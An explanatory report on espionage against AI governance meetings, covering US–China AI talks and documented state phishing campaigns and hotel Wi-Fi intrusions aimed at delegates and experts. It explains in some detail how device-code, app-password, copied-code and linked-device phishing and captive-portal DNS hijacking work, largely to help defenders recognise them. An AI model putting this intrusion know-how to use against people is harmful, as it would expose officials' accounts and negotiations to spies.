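# Security of AI Governance Meetings against Espionage and Influence Operations

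## What AI governance meetings discuss and who would want to know

AI governance is the rules, agreements and institutions through which governments and companies try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it develops in meetings. Heads of government hold summits, officials negotiate directly or through the United Nations, government laboratories compare test results for AI models, and professors and retired officials keep up unofficial conversations with their counterparts abroad. Any such organised meeting is called a convening.

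AI governance meetings, like other diplomatic meetings, attract eavesdroppers because a negotiator who knows the other side's instructions gets a better deal. Some of the information shared at these meetings is also valuable to people outside the negotiations. A test report may explain how to get dangerous help from a chatbot, and a description of a data centre may show a saboteur where the power comes in.

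Espionage is the secret collection of confidential information, usually by or for a state. An influence operation is covert or deceptive activity, again by or for a state, that aims to change what participants or the public believe or decide. A leak is the disclosure of confidential material by someone with authorised access to it, whether out of conscience, out of spite, or to help one faction in an argument.

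Accusations of spying and covert foreign influence, as well as leaks, surrounded US President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists a White House memo that accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies; charges, which prosecutors unsealed 48 hours before Trump landed, against the mayor of a Californian city for acting as an illegal agent of the Chinese government; and a US intelligence assessment that was leaked to the press. The memo and the charges are one government's accusations against another, and the memo concerns company secrets, not meetings, but they show the atmosphere in which the two governments met to discuss AI.

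### The meetings

The AI summits are the best-known AI governance meetings. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable models. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland plans to host the next one in Geneva in 2027. Most of a summit happens in public, but delegates also meet privately in side rooms, and officials draft the closing statement confidentially, starting months ahead and working mostly by email. The American and British governments declined to sign the final text in Paris, and other delegations would have wanted to know that they intended to do so before they announced it.

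The United Nations does much of its work on AI in Geneva. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and scheduled its first session there for July 2026. The city also hosts the Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics. The Chinese government prefers to make worldwide rules through the UN. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said in September 2026 that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The American position is close to the opposite, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Because nearly two hundred member states take part, a UN draft does not stay private for long, but delegations can still hope to protect the instructions they bring from their capitals.

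Technical staff from AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models, meet separately. Official names vary, and the British body is now called the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Ten members launched a network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, and since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare results. Few outsiders follow these meetings, which involve more sensitive technical material than summits do.

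In unofficial expert dialogues, which diplomats call track II, participants do not formally represent their governments, though they often know people who do, and they cannot commit anyone to anything. Brookings' *From Geneva: AI, security, and US-China dialogue* (2026), Ryan Hass's interview with R. David Edelman, draws on seven years in one such dialogue on AI and national security. Participants try out ideas that officials cannot yet put forward. They usually use university or private accounts, without government security staff to protect them.

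### The United States and China

The most closely watched meetings are those between the United States and China, which have been intermittent. The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, in Lima, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but their governments held no second round of AI talks before Biden left office.

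Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025 and again during Trump's state visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, where they agreed to resume talks on AI. It is hard to say how firm that agreement was. On 25 May, Fudan University in Shanghai credited the visit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue (Fudan University, 2026). *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists run from Stanford, was more guarded and found "uncertain promise" in the new channels. *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) dates the announcement of the AI talks only to July.

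The plans leaked in early September, when two people briefed on the discussions told Reuters that a dialogue on AI safety would take place in the middle of the month, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. One of them added that the US had floated asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reports that a White House official responded that no AI-related meeting was planned for mid-September. The Japanese outlet Nikkei Asia, also relying on unnamed sources, reported that at the coming summit the Americans wanted to curb AI-directed cyberattacks and the Chinese wanted to reopen the question of export controls on advanced chips. Stan noted that neither agenda was final.

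The leak turned out to be mostly right. On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. AI was on the agenda, but as part of a round of trade consultations rather than at a separate meeting. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the US had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*), while the Chinese state news agency Xinhua mentioned issues "relating to AI" without giving specifics. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Because the same delegations now handle tariffs, chips and AI, an intruder in one trade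 official's mailbox may collect material on all three.

The proposal became an agreement during Xi's visit to Washington, which included a summit on 24 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", a further exchange by November and a bilateral channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI, and the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese notice, Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), confirms the dialogue and the channel but refers to artificial intelligence throughout. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough, though analysts valued the new working groups. Each group also adds staff, drafts and email that need protection.

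Little is publicly known about how the US–China channel for AI incidents will work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that the two governments would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, with no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not settle who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments may not have decided, or may have kept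 their decisions secret. A third country or criminal group that learned the alert thresholds would know how much it could do before either government contacted the other.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. They are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

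### What participants want to keep to themselves

A negotiator's reservation point, the worst terms they would accept before walking away, is normally kept secret. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier chip made by the American company Nvidia, remained the best AI chip China could buy under licence, and that Trump had taken a "very firm line". He also played down earlier differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. A Chinese negotiator would want to know how firm the line really was, and whether the Treasury would trade away something the Commerce Department would not. The Americans would want to know the equivalent about China. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and guessed that it was "probably many years behind". Knowing Beijing's own estimate of that lag would help him judge what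 a concession on chips was worth.

An evaluation result is the outcome of a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, together with the evidence, which may be a one-line summary or a complete record of how the testers got the model to misbehave. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. For AI, it could involve counting chips or inspecting data centres, so the people designing the checks have to tell each other about sites they would rather not discuss.

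| Confidential item | Where it comes up | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation points and instructions from the capital | Bilateral talks, UN drafting, summit declarations | The state across the table; allies who fear a deal at their expense; a host state with its own stake in the outcome |
| Drafts and comments on them | Every official negotiation | Companies that a rule would bind; states left out of the room |
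| Capability estimates, of one's own models or a rival's | Bilateral talks, expert dialogues | Rival states; competing companies and their investors |
| Evaluation results | Meetings of safety institutes, exchanges between governments | Competing developers; criminals and hostile states looking for a way round a model's safeguards |
| Data-centre details | Verification talks | Rival militaries and intelligence services; competing companies |
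| Contact lists, agendas and travel plans | Every convening, unofficial ones included | Anyone preparing the next intrusion |

The host state controls a meeting's venue, networks and police, so it may be able to collect several of these items without breaking into anything. Allies belong in the table too, because a government that shares a friendly state's broad aims may still want to know whether that state is about to settle for less than it promised.

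Companies would like to read the drafts early, and some of them are also targets. Under the proposal that leaked in September, the laboratories would share information about cyberattacks, so their staff would bring records of security failures into a channel that connects to a foreign government. Competitors would value those records, and so would criminals looking for weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet.

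The participant list, in the last row of the table, gives names, employers, email addresses and often hotels. An attacker can use it to learn who expects to hear from whom. It is probably the easiest item in the table to steal, since it passes through event companies, caterers and visa offices, yet most organisers treat it as routine.

### How to read the evidence

The best-documented cases of spying on meetings come from climate, trade, G20 and nuclear diplomacy. It is reasonable to infer that AI meetings face similar risks, because the delegates use the same phones, hotels and email systems, but those cases don't show how often anyone targets AI meetings.

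Much of the public record comes from security companies' reports on the attackers they find. These companies see little beyond their customers' computers and accounts. A large foreign ministry may be a customer, but a four-person institute that runs an expert dialogue probably is not, and neither are many ministries in poorer countries, so intrusions there tend to go unrecorded. The reports also serve as advertising, which favours striking cases over routine ones, and a company may hesitate to expose its home government's operations.

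Victims have their own reasons not to disclose a break-in. A delegation that announces one admits to its partners that it may have exposed their papers as well as its own, and it also tells the intruder what it has noticed. Intelligence services sometimes prefer to leave a discovered intruder in place and watch.

Attribution is a judgement, made with a stated level of confidence, about who carried out an operation. Analysts compare code, servers, working hours and choice of targets, and government analysts also use secret sources that they will not disclose. The result is a probability, which American intelligence analysts express under a written standard where "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99 per cent. They rate their confidence in the underlying sources separately. Attackers can also plant false clues. The malicious software that disrupted computer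 systems at the Pyeongchang Winter Olympics during the opening ceremony in February 2018 contained traces that pointed to a North Korean group, but the American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence.

Even if every known operation were attributed correctly, the sample would be skewed, because the public learns only of operations that somebody discovered. Suppose a careless group and a careful group each run 100 operations against diplomatic meetings, and defenders discover 20 per cent of the careless group's and 2 per cent of the careful group's. A reader of the public record would see 20 cases against 2 and conclude that the careless group was ten times as active, though both were equally active. A count of known cases will also make email look more dominant than it is, because mass emails leave copies in thousands of inboxes, while a microphone in a meeting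 room may leave no trace.

Official statements also need careful reading. In early September, the White House denied only that an AI-related meeting was "currently" planned for mid-September, and two weeks later the officials named in the leak were discussing AI in New York. The anonymous sources were right about the lead negotiator but wrong about the format, and readers cannot know why they talked.

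## Fake invitations and stolen accounts

Phishing uses a deceptive message to get someone to hand over access to an account or install malicious software. When the targets are meeting attendees, the message is often an invitation. Delegates and policy experts often hear from strangers, and accepting an invitation usually means replying, registering and opening an attachment, which is most of what an attacker needs them to do.

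Attackers have posed as conference organisers for years. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks target international conference attendees* (2020) describes how an Iranian group, Phosphorus, sent fake invitations to the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of leaders and defence officials, and to the Think 20 summit in Saudi Arabia, where policy institutes prepare ideas for the G20. The emails, written in near-perfect English, went to more than 100 former officials, academics and other experts, and offered remote sessions to people who did not want to travel during the pandemic. Phosphorus got into the accounts of several recipients, including former ambassadors.

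The methods were simple by current standards. The senders used free webmail accounts with names like "munichconference" and collected passwords on imitation websites. Microsoft advised people to check the sender's address and the links. It also said that two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code on a phone, would stop most such attacks. The advice was reasonable against imitation websites, but it does much less against many of the attacks of 2025 and 2026, in which the sign-in page is genuine and the victim completes the second step for the attacker.

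### An attack step by step

The most detailed public account from a target's side concerns Keir Giles, a British expert on the Russian military at Chatham House, a London policy institute. Giles showed his correspondence to the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital spying. *Same Sea, New Phish* (Scott-Railton, Brown and Marczak, 2025) reconstructs the exchange.

An attacker first works out what kind of invitation the target would find normal. Giles is used to being consulted, so the attacker offered him a consultation with the US State Department. Most of the information needed for this is public, in institutes' staff pages and conference programmes. Some groups also check which email addresses are in use. Since mid-2025, a China-aligned group that the security company Proofpoint calls TA416 has been sending emails with hidden images to diplomatic missions to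 the EU and NATO. When somebody opens the message, the image loads from the attacker's server, and the attacker learns that the address is in use.

The first email reached Giles on 22 May 2025. The sender's name was "Claudie S. Weber", and the researchers found no evidence that she exists. It came from a Gmail account, but the sender had copied in four addresses at the State Department's real domain, so colleagues seemed to be following the conversation. The attacker had probably made up these addresses. The department's mail server apparently accepts messages to addresses that do not exist, so replies to them would not bounce. The email contained nothing malicious and arrived during Washington office hours. It was fluent but a little generic, and the researchers thought a language model might have helped write it.

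Giles replied that the date might not suit him. The attacker didn't press him, and suggested that he register for the department's guest platform so that he could join in future. The attacker then sent a PDF with official-looking markings and a revision history, which explained how to create an "app password" for his Google account and send it to his contact. When Giles ran into trouble, the attacker passed on questions from an invented IT team and asked for screenshots of the security settings on his work and personal accounts. When he managed the procedure on an account that the attacker presumably didn't want, the attacker steered him towards the others. The attack took more than ten exchanges over several weeks, and Giles has said that the slow pace helped to keep the story credible.

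Other attacks use a web page instead of a PDF. The page copies the look of a real conference site and has a form for the guest's details, so even a target who becomes suspicious after filling it in has already given the attacker information useful for the next attempt.

With an app password, an attacker can connect an ordinary mail program to the account and read everything in it. This puts no malicious software on the victim's computer, so a virus scanner has nothing to find. Giles handed over app passwords for several accounts. His records showed a suspicious login attempt on 4 June, and Google later spotted the operation, locked the accounts and disabled the attacker's address. He suspects that whoever has his mail will alter some of it and publish it.

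An attacker with a stolen mailbox can also reply to the victim's contacts in unfinished conversations, where a colleague has little reason to doubt a message from the right address. Attackers used this method around a conference in Belgrade in the autumn of 2025.

### Why two-factor login does not stop it

Two-factor login protects the moment of signing in. After a successful sign-in, the service issues a token that keeps the user's phone or laptop signed in. Newer attacks target this token, or an equivalent, rather than the password. The victim completes the real sign-in, including the second step, and the attacker obtains the token.

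Device-code phishing abuses a sign-in feature for televisions, meeting-room screens and other equipment without a proper keyboard. The equipment displays a short code, which its owner types into a sign-in page on a phone or laptop. An attacker requests a code on their own machine and presents it to the target as part of joining a meeting. Entering the code signs the attacker in to the target's account. Microsoft (2025) described a campaign that did this with fake invitations to Teams video meetings, and noted that the attacker's access lasts as long as the sign-in tokens stay valid. The company judged with moderate confidence that the group responsible was aligned with Russian interests.

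A device code expires after 15 minutes, so the attackers in one early campaign chatted with their targets in real time and made sure they were expecting the invitation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Target Microsoft 365 Accounts with Device Code Phishing*. A new acquaintance who is keen for a delegate to be at the keyboard at a particular time may be planning this kind of attack.

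App passwords exist for older programs that cannot handle two-factor login. Google generates a 16-character code that lets any program into the mailbox without a second step. The code works until the owner revokes it, so the attacker does not have to act quickly. In the Giles case, the attacker told him to name the password "ms.state.gov", which looked official but was only a label that he alone could see. Google sends a notification whenever somebody creates an app password, but a victim who has just created one expects it.

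A third technique exploits the option to sign in to one service with an account from another, usually Microsoft or Google. After the user signs in, the browser opens a page whose address contains a short-lived code, which the receiving service normally exchanges for a token. The attacker asks the victim to copy that address, or a "verification code", into the chat, and then exchanges the code for the token.

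Linked-device phishing aims to get access to a messaging account. WhatsApp and Signal let users link a laptop to their phone so they can read messages on both. An attacker who persuades a target to link the attacker's device will receive new messages at the same time as the target. The attacker doesn't need to break the encryption, because the app treats the linked device as the owner's. The attack also exposes the messages of everyone else in the victim's group chats.

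| Method | Typical pretext | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Device code | A meeting code to enter on Microsoft's own sign-in page | The code came from a correspondent or a web page, and the delegate is not setting up any equipment |
| App password | Registration as a guest on a government or conference platform | No organiser needs a password from the guest's own email account |
| Copied address or verification code | A last step to complete registration | Real registrations do not end with the guest sending back the address of a page |
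| Linked device | A secure call, an encrypted chat or a message from "support" | The request would add a device to the delegate's account, which joining a call does not require |

Attackers also still use imitation sign-in pages, which have improved since 2020. In April 2025 the Russia-affiliated group Void Blizzard invited people to a fake European Defense and Security Summit, using a PDF with a QR code that led to a counterfeit sign-in page, according to TechNadu's *Russia-Affiliated Void Blizzard Impersonates European Defense & Security Summit in Phishing Emails*. Such pages immediately relay whatever the victim types, including the second factor, to the real service, and the attacker keeps the resulting session. A physical security key defeats them because it checks the site's address, but it doesn't help a delegate who enters an attacker's code on the genuine page.

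### Russian campaigns around European conferences

Google calls the group that deceived Giles UNC6293. In *What's in an ASP?*, a June 2025 report from Google's threat-intelligence team, Roncone and Shields (2025) described it as a likely Russian state-sponsored group that had been approaching academics and critics of Russia since at least April. They had only low confidence that it was connected to APT29, the hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR. By August 2026 Google had raised this to moderate confidence, according to Paganini (2026) in *Fake Conferences, OAuth and WhatsApp*. Bitdefender notes that Google has high confidence in the broader judgement that the group is connected to Russia.

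Within weeks of Google's first report on UNC6293, the group opened new accounts with similar names and wrote again to people who had answered its earlier emails, still claiming to be from the State Department. It also began sending calendar invitations that mixed genuine Zoom and Google Meet links with a Microsoft sign-in link under its control. In October 2025 it was still using screenshots from its June instructions. By June 2026 it had added the trick with the copied address or verification code. It usually uses stories about diplomatic events and upcoming conferences, and approaches fewer than five people at a time, so its targets are unlikely to hear about it from one another.

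Google first identified a related group, UNC7005, in February 2026. It considers the group less skilled and more careless, and links it to APT29. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* (2026) reports that Microsoft calls the group Storm-2945 and treats it as part of Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29. The two companies see different traffic from different customers, so their agreement is some evidence for the link, though they also read each other's work.

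In May 2026 UNC7005 copied the invitation page of GLOBSEC, an annual security conference in central Europe. Visitors filled in a detailed registration form, which included a choice of wine for a fake dinner, and then saw a Microsoft device code to enter. The form still contained a reference to "Embassy security policy", apparently left over from an earlier version. Google flagged the page quickly, and within days the group had changed it and blamed "technical difficulties". Paganini's report does not give the number of victims. ITPro's *Russian hackers tried to lure diplomats with wine tasting* describes similar invitations that UNC7005's parent group sent to European diplomats in 2025, which appeared to come from a foreign ministry.

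In late May the group also offered American academics, diplomats and Russia specialists a "Summit Companion App" for reading a document in support of Ukraine. The app installed commercially available software that steals saved passwords and browser sessions. In May and June the group ran fake WhatsApp pages that tricked people into linking the attacker's device to their accounts. If someone then chose to take a call, the page requested access to the camera and microphone and recorded them while a fake ringing sequence played, according to CyberInsider. Another campaign tampered with Wi-Fi sign-in pages at hotels and conference centres, and Google traces its servers to UNC7005.

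Many of the accounts these groups target are personal. An institute's security staff cannot see a break-in at someone's private Gmail, and they may never see the first approach if it came over an encrypted messenger. The attacker may have had access to the mail for weeks before using the account to message colleagues. This is probably the biggest weakness for track II dialogues.

*BCSP Targeted by State-Sponsored Cyber Attack* (2025), a press release of 28 November from the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy, describes attacks connected with the Belgrade Security Conference, which the centre organises. In October, several of the centre's partners received messages from unknown foreign numbers. The senders posed as the centre's staff and said a colleague would soon send conference materials. Shortly afterwards, emails arrived from a real account that the attackers had taken over. Someone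 also put up a copy of the conference website to collect credentials. The centre counted more than 10,000 attack attempts on the real site, though this figure probably includes a lot of automated scanning. It also reported attempts to get into its servers and the devices of two staff members.

The American security company Volexity linked the fake registration sites for the Belgrade conference and the Brussels Indo-Pacific Dialogue to a Russian group it calls UTA0355, according to Cyber Security News' *Russian Hackers Spoof European Events in Targeted Phishing Attacks*. Paubox's *European security events exploited in Russian phishing campaigns* reports that in the Belgrade case the attackers sent a Microsoft sign-in link in an existing email conversation and asked the target to send back the web address that appeared after signing in. For Brussels they used device codes. Once inside an account,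 UTA0355 often registered a new device under the name of one the victim already owned, so that an administrator would not notice it.

The Belgrade incidents are harder to attribute than the press release's title suggests. Microsoft told the centre that Forest Blizzard, a group under Russian military intelligence (the GRU), had compromised some of its accounts. The centre lists the conference incidents separately and doesn't attribute them to anyone. Volexity uses its label for a set of similar operations, not a particular agency. Earlier in 2025, Volexity had been unable to tie comparable campaigns to a specific government group, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers phish OAuth codes, take over Microsoft 365 accounts*. Two Russian services may have targeted the same institute, or the labels may overlap.

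### The messaging accounts of EU officials

In July 2026 the European Union's cyber defence unit told national governments in a presentation that the takeover of high-ranking officials' accounts was among the year's top threats. Politico obtained the presentation, and The Next Web's *EU officials were targeted on WhatsApp, an internal document shows* (2026) summarises it. The unit described the approaches as state-sponsored, with personal messages written for particular officials. This was the first time an EU authority had formally attributed such attacks to a foreign government, but the EU has not said publicly which one. It also has not published how many officials were targeted or how many accounts were lost.

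At least five national agencies issued warnings in March 2026 about campaigns on Signal and WhatsApp, and Dutch intelligence attributed the campaigns to Russia. In the version they described, the attacker poses as a Signal support chatbot and persuades the target to hand over a code that lets the attacker link a second device. In June the FBI reported that Russian intelligence hackers had kept reading a target's Signal messages after the target changed phones, so getting a new phone may not help.

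The European Commission had earlier told some of its most senior officials to close a Signal group because it feared hacking. But according to the same presentation, the EU's institutions have no common system for exchanging sensitive and classified documents, which very likely pushes some work back onto commercial apps. If a delegation agrees its position in a group chat the night before a vote, one careless member can expose the whole discussion.

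### Chinese campaigns around trade talks

In the summer of 2025, shortly before American and Chinese officials met in Sweden for trade talks, people who followed or advised on the negotiations received emails in the name of John Moolenaar, the Republican congressman who chairs the House select committee on China. Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* lists the recipients as US government agencies, business groups, Washington law firms, think tanks and at least one foreign government. The sender asked for comments on draft legislation and attached a document containing spyware. According to the Wall Street Journal, analysts traced the spyware to a group tied to China's Ministry of State Security. The FBI and the Capitol Police opened investigations.

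The pretext suited the timing. Comments on a draft sanctions bill reveal what the commenter thinks Washington can tolerate, which would interest a Chinese negotiator even if the spyware failed.

Proofpoint's *Going Underground* describes emails from what appears to be the same operation, run by a group the company calls TA415. They went out throughout July and August, so some were sent after the Swedish talks. The first message, in July, appeared to come from the US-China Business Council and invited specialists to a closed-door briefing on Taiwan and China. The Moolenaar emails followed. Both linked to password-protected archives on ordinary file-sharing services. Anyone who opened the file saw a damaged PDF while the attacker set up remote access in the background through a legitimate Microsoft tool for software developers, which security software is less likely to block.

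Proofpoint attributes the campaign to TA415 with high confidence, citing several independent overlaps in servers and methods. TA415 is better known as APT41. The US government indicted members of the group in 2020 and says it works as a private contractor in Chengdu. Some of those indicted reportedly claimed connections to the Ministry of State Security. Proofpoint thought the aim was probably to learn where US–China economic relations were heading. Neither Axios nor Proofpoint gives the number of victims.

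According to The Hacker News (2025), the committee described the emails at the time as part of an "ongoing" series of espionage campaigns. The committee was targeted again in a Chinese effort aimed at its staff, which the New York Times reported in May 2026. Moolenaar responded that Chinese agents often use harmless-looking enquiries to get sensitive information from congressional offices (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). The US–China trade track now includes the AI talks.

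In another campaign, which involved no meeting, hackers sent files that looked like US policy briefings or diplomatic summaries to officials who worked on diplomacy, elections and international coordination between late December 2025 and mid-January 2026. Opening one was enough to infect the computer, according to Axios' *Chinese phishers impersonate U.S. policy briefings*. The Israeli security company Dream attributed the emails to Mustang Panda, a group that the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs. Dream's chief executive, Shalev Hulio, said that the campaign had infected "a lot of people" but that the company did not know who or how many. He was also promoting the AI agent that had found the campaign, so his estimate deserves some caution.

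Counts of infected machines are rare, but Cisco's research team, Talos, found about 350 compromised computers and other devices in eight Asian countries in a campaign that lasted from September 2025 to July 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*). The lures included fake invitations to real events, and early targets included Taiwan's universities and think tanks. Such campaigns are getting easier to run. According to The Next Web, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their number of attacks after handing routine tasks to AI models.

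### AI experts and AI summits

The first well-documented phishing attack on AI specialists took place in May 2024. Proofpoint's *Artificial Sweetener* describes an email sent from a free account to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected directly to one leading American AI organisation. The sender mentioned an AI tool, asked to be put in touch with technical staff and attached an archive called "some problems". The archive contained SugarGh0st, a program that gives its operator control of the computer and records what the user types. Cisco Talos found that other attackers had disguised the same program as a conference application form.

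Proofpoint thought the sender probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. The evidence pointed to Chinese-speaking operators, but the company had nothing further to support that attribution and could not say with high confidence which state objective, if any, the emails served. The emails were sent at about the time Reuters reported American plans to restrict Chinese access to generative AI, but the timing only suggests a connection.

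In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that a suspected China-based group, SweetSpecter, had posed as a ChatGPT user earlier that year and sent OpenAI staff customer-support emails with malicious attachments. The company's filters stopped the emails before they reached corporate inboxes (Fiegerman, 2024, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*). Proofpoint had called its group UNK_SweetSpecter, and in both accounts the sender claimed to be a user with a problem. The two disclosures may therefore describe a single campaign, though Proofpoint did not name the organisation it was referring to.

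People who attended the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 also received deceptive messages by SMS and WhatsApp. The Tribune's *Govt warns of phishing messages targeting AI summit attendees* (2026) reports that the IndiaAI Mission, the government body behind the summit, warned that these messages promising "refunds" were not official. Digital Watch's *Phishing messages target IndiaAI and Impact Summit 2026 participants* reports that they asked for full card numbers, WhatsApp numbers and other contact details. The messages appear to be ordinary fraud, but they still matter to organisers because the senders may have had a list of attendees. The senders may equally have messaged many people in the hope that some had attended.

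The case closest to AI governance began on 8 July 2026, less than eight weeks after Trump's visit to Beijing. A China-aligned group that Proofpoint calls TA419 wrote to AI experts at American universities, think tanks and law firms. It first posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House science office, and then as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, a well-known foreign-policy expert. *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the group also posed as an employee of the AI company Anthropic.

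The emails invited their readers to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or contribute to a Senate report on AI export controls, neither of which existed. As in the Giles case, the first message was harmless and meant to get a reply. According to Greig, anyone who answered received a link that led, through several redirections, to a fake page for OneDrive, Microsoft's file-storage service, where the group hoped to collect their login details. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the targets were the experts' Microsoft 365 accounts, which hold both mail and documents.

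TA419 approached fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026). Some of them may not have been deceived. *State-linked actor targets US AI policy experts in credential phishing campaigns* (Jones, 2026) reports that the aim was to learn about American AI strategy and regulation. Independent experts are useful targets for this because they comment on drafts, talk to officials and sometimes take part in track II dialogues. The group had previously targeted American and Japanese think tanks, universities and defence contractors.

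As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a state operation against an actual AI governance meeting, such as a copied registration page for an AI summit or a fake invitation to a working group of the AI safety institutes. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. TA419's emails went to so few people that only one security company brought them to light, twelve weeks after the first was sent.

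## Compromised hotels, conference networks and rooms

An intruder in the conference hotel's network can reach everyone who stays there, whereas a phishing email reaches one delegate at a time and fails if the delegate ignores it. Delegations that would never share an office use the same Wi-Fi, lifts, telephone exchange and cleaners, and none of them chose the equipment or hired the staff. Organisers also announce the venue weeks or months ahead, which gives an intruder time to prepare.

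### A false page on the hotel Wi-Fi

The campaign against hotel and conference Wi-Fi that Google traced to UNC7005 works through the captive portal, the sign-in or terms page that guests see when they first connect, before they get internet access. Microsoft (2026) calls the group Storm-2945 and the campaign CaptiveCrunch.

When a laptop or phone joins a new network, it checks for a portal by requesting a small test page from a fixed address, usually one that belongs to Microsoft, Apple or Google. The device is online if the expected answer comes back, and assumes there is a portal if a different one does. Windows then offers a link that opens the browser on an unencrypted page, as text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2026) explains, and the network is supposed to replace that page with its own. If the page were encrypted, the browser would detect the replacement and show a warning. The guest's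 device therefore accepts whatever the network sends.

The CaptiveCrunch operators took over the gateways that connect all of a venue's guests to the internet. A gateway also handles the guests' DNS requests, which look up the numerical address for a website's name, so whoever controls it can send a browser to a computer of their choice. On an encrypted site, the browser would normally notice that the computer could not prove its identity. The connection test requires no such proof, so a false answer gets through.

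*DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi* (Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues, 2026), published by the security company ReliaQuest, was the first report on the campaign. In the cases ReliaQuest investigated, the gateways answered every DNS request with an address the attackers controlled. Choosing a different DNS service, such as Google's public one, did not protect a guest, because the request still left the laptop unencrypted and the gateway could read it and forge the reply.

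The guest saw a web page saying that the browser or operating system needed an update, or that an automatic repair had failed. Some versions then told the guest to fix the problem manually by opening a command window and running a "verification" script, which installed the malware. Security researchers call this trick ClickFix. Some of the pages also told Android users to download and install an app. Hotel Wi-Fi often produces odd pages and minor faults, so a guest in a hurry to get online may not find any of this strange.

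A virtual private network (VPN) sends a device's traffic through an encrypted connection to the employer. Capraro and colleagues recommend one that starts automatically and carries all traffic, including DNS requests. Once running, it stops the false DNS answers, but a guest usually has to get past the portal before the VPN can connect, and the fake update appears during that gap.

### What the malware collects

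The main program, which Microsoft calls CornFlake, shows a fake progress window while it installs. The operators can choose among eight designs, including a Windows Update screen that asks the user not to turn off the computer. CornFlake then records keystrokes, takes screenshots and copies the clipboard's contents. It searches USB sticks when someone plugs them in and uploads documents and saved emails in batches of up to 1,000 files or 500 megabytes.

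The malware can also record through the microphone and take pictures with the webcam. If a delegate carries an infected laptop into a closed session, it can record people who never used the hotel Wi-Fi. The operators' control panel shows which infected computers have a camera and a microphone, and lets an operator start a recording.

A second program, ChocoShell, steals saved passwords, browser sessions and Microsoft 365 sign-in tokens. It runs in memory and then deletes its traces. The tokens may let the attackers keep reading a delegate's mail long after the delegate has gone home.

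The known dates, from Microsoft and ReliaQuest, are these:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Storm-2945 begins a series of phishing campaigns, some of them with device codes |
| Early May | Microsoft first sees the group altering traffic on networks with captive portals |
| June | Earliest activity that ReliaQuest has traced |
| 3 July | First sighting of the CornFlake file whose fingerprint Microsoft published |
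| 16 July | Some of the false pages begin to ask guests for device codes |
| 23 July | ReliaQuest publishes its report |

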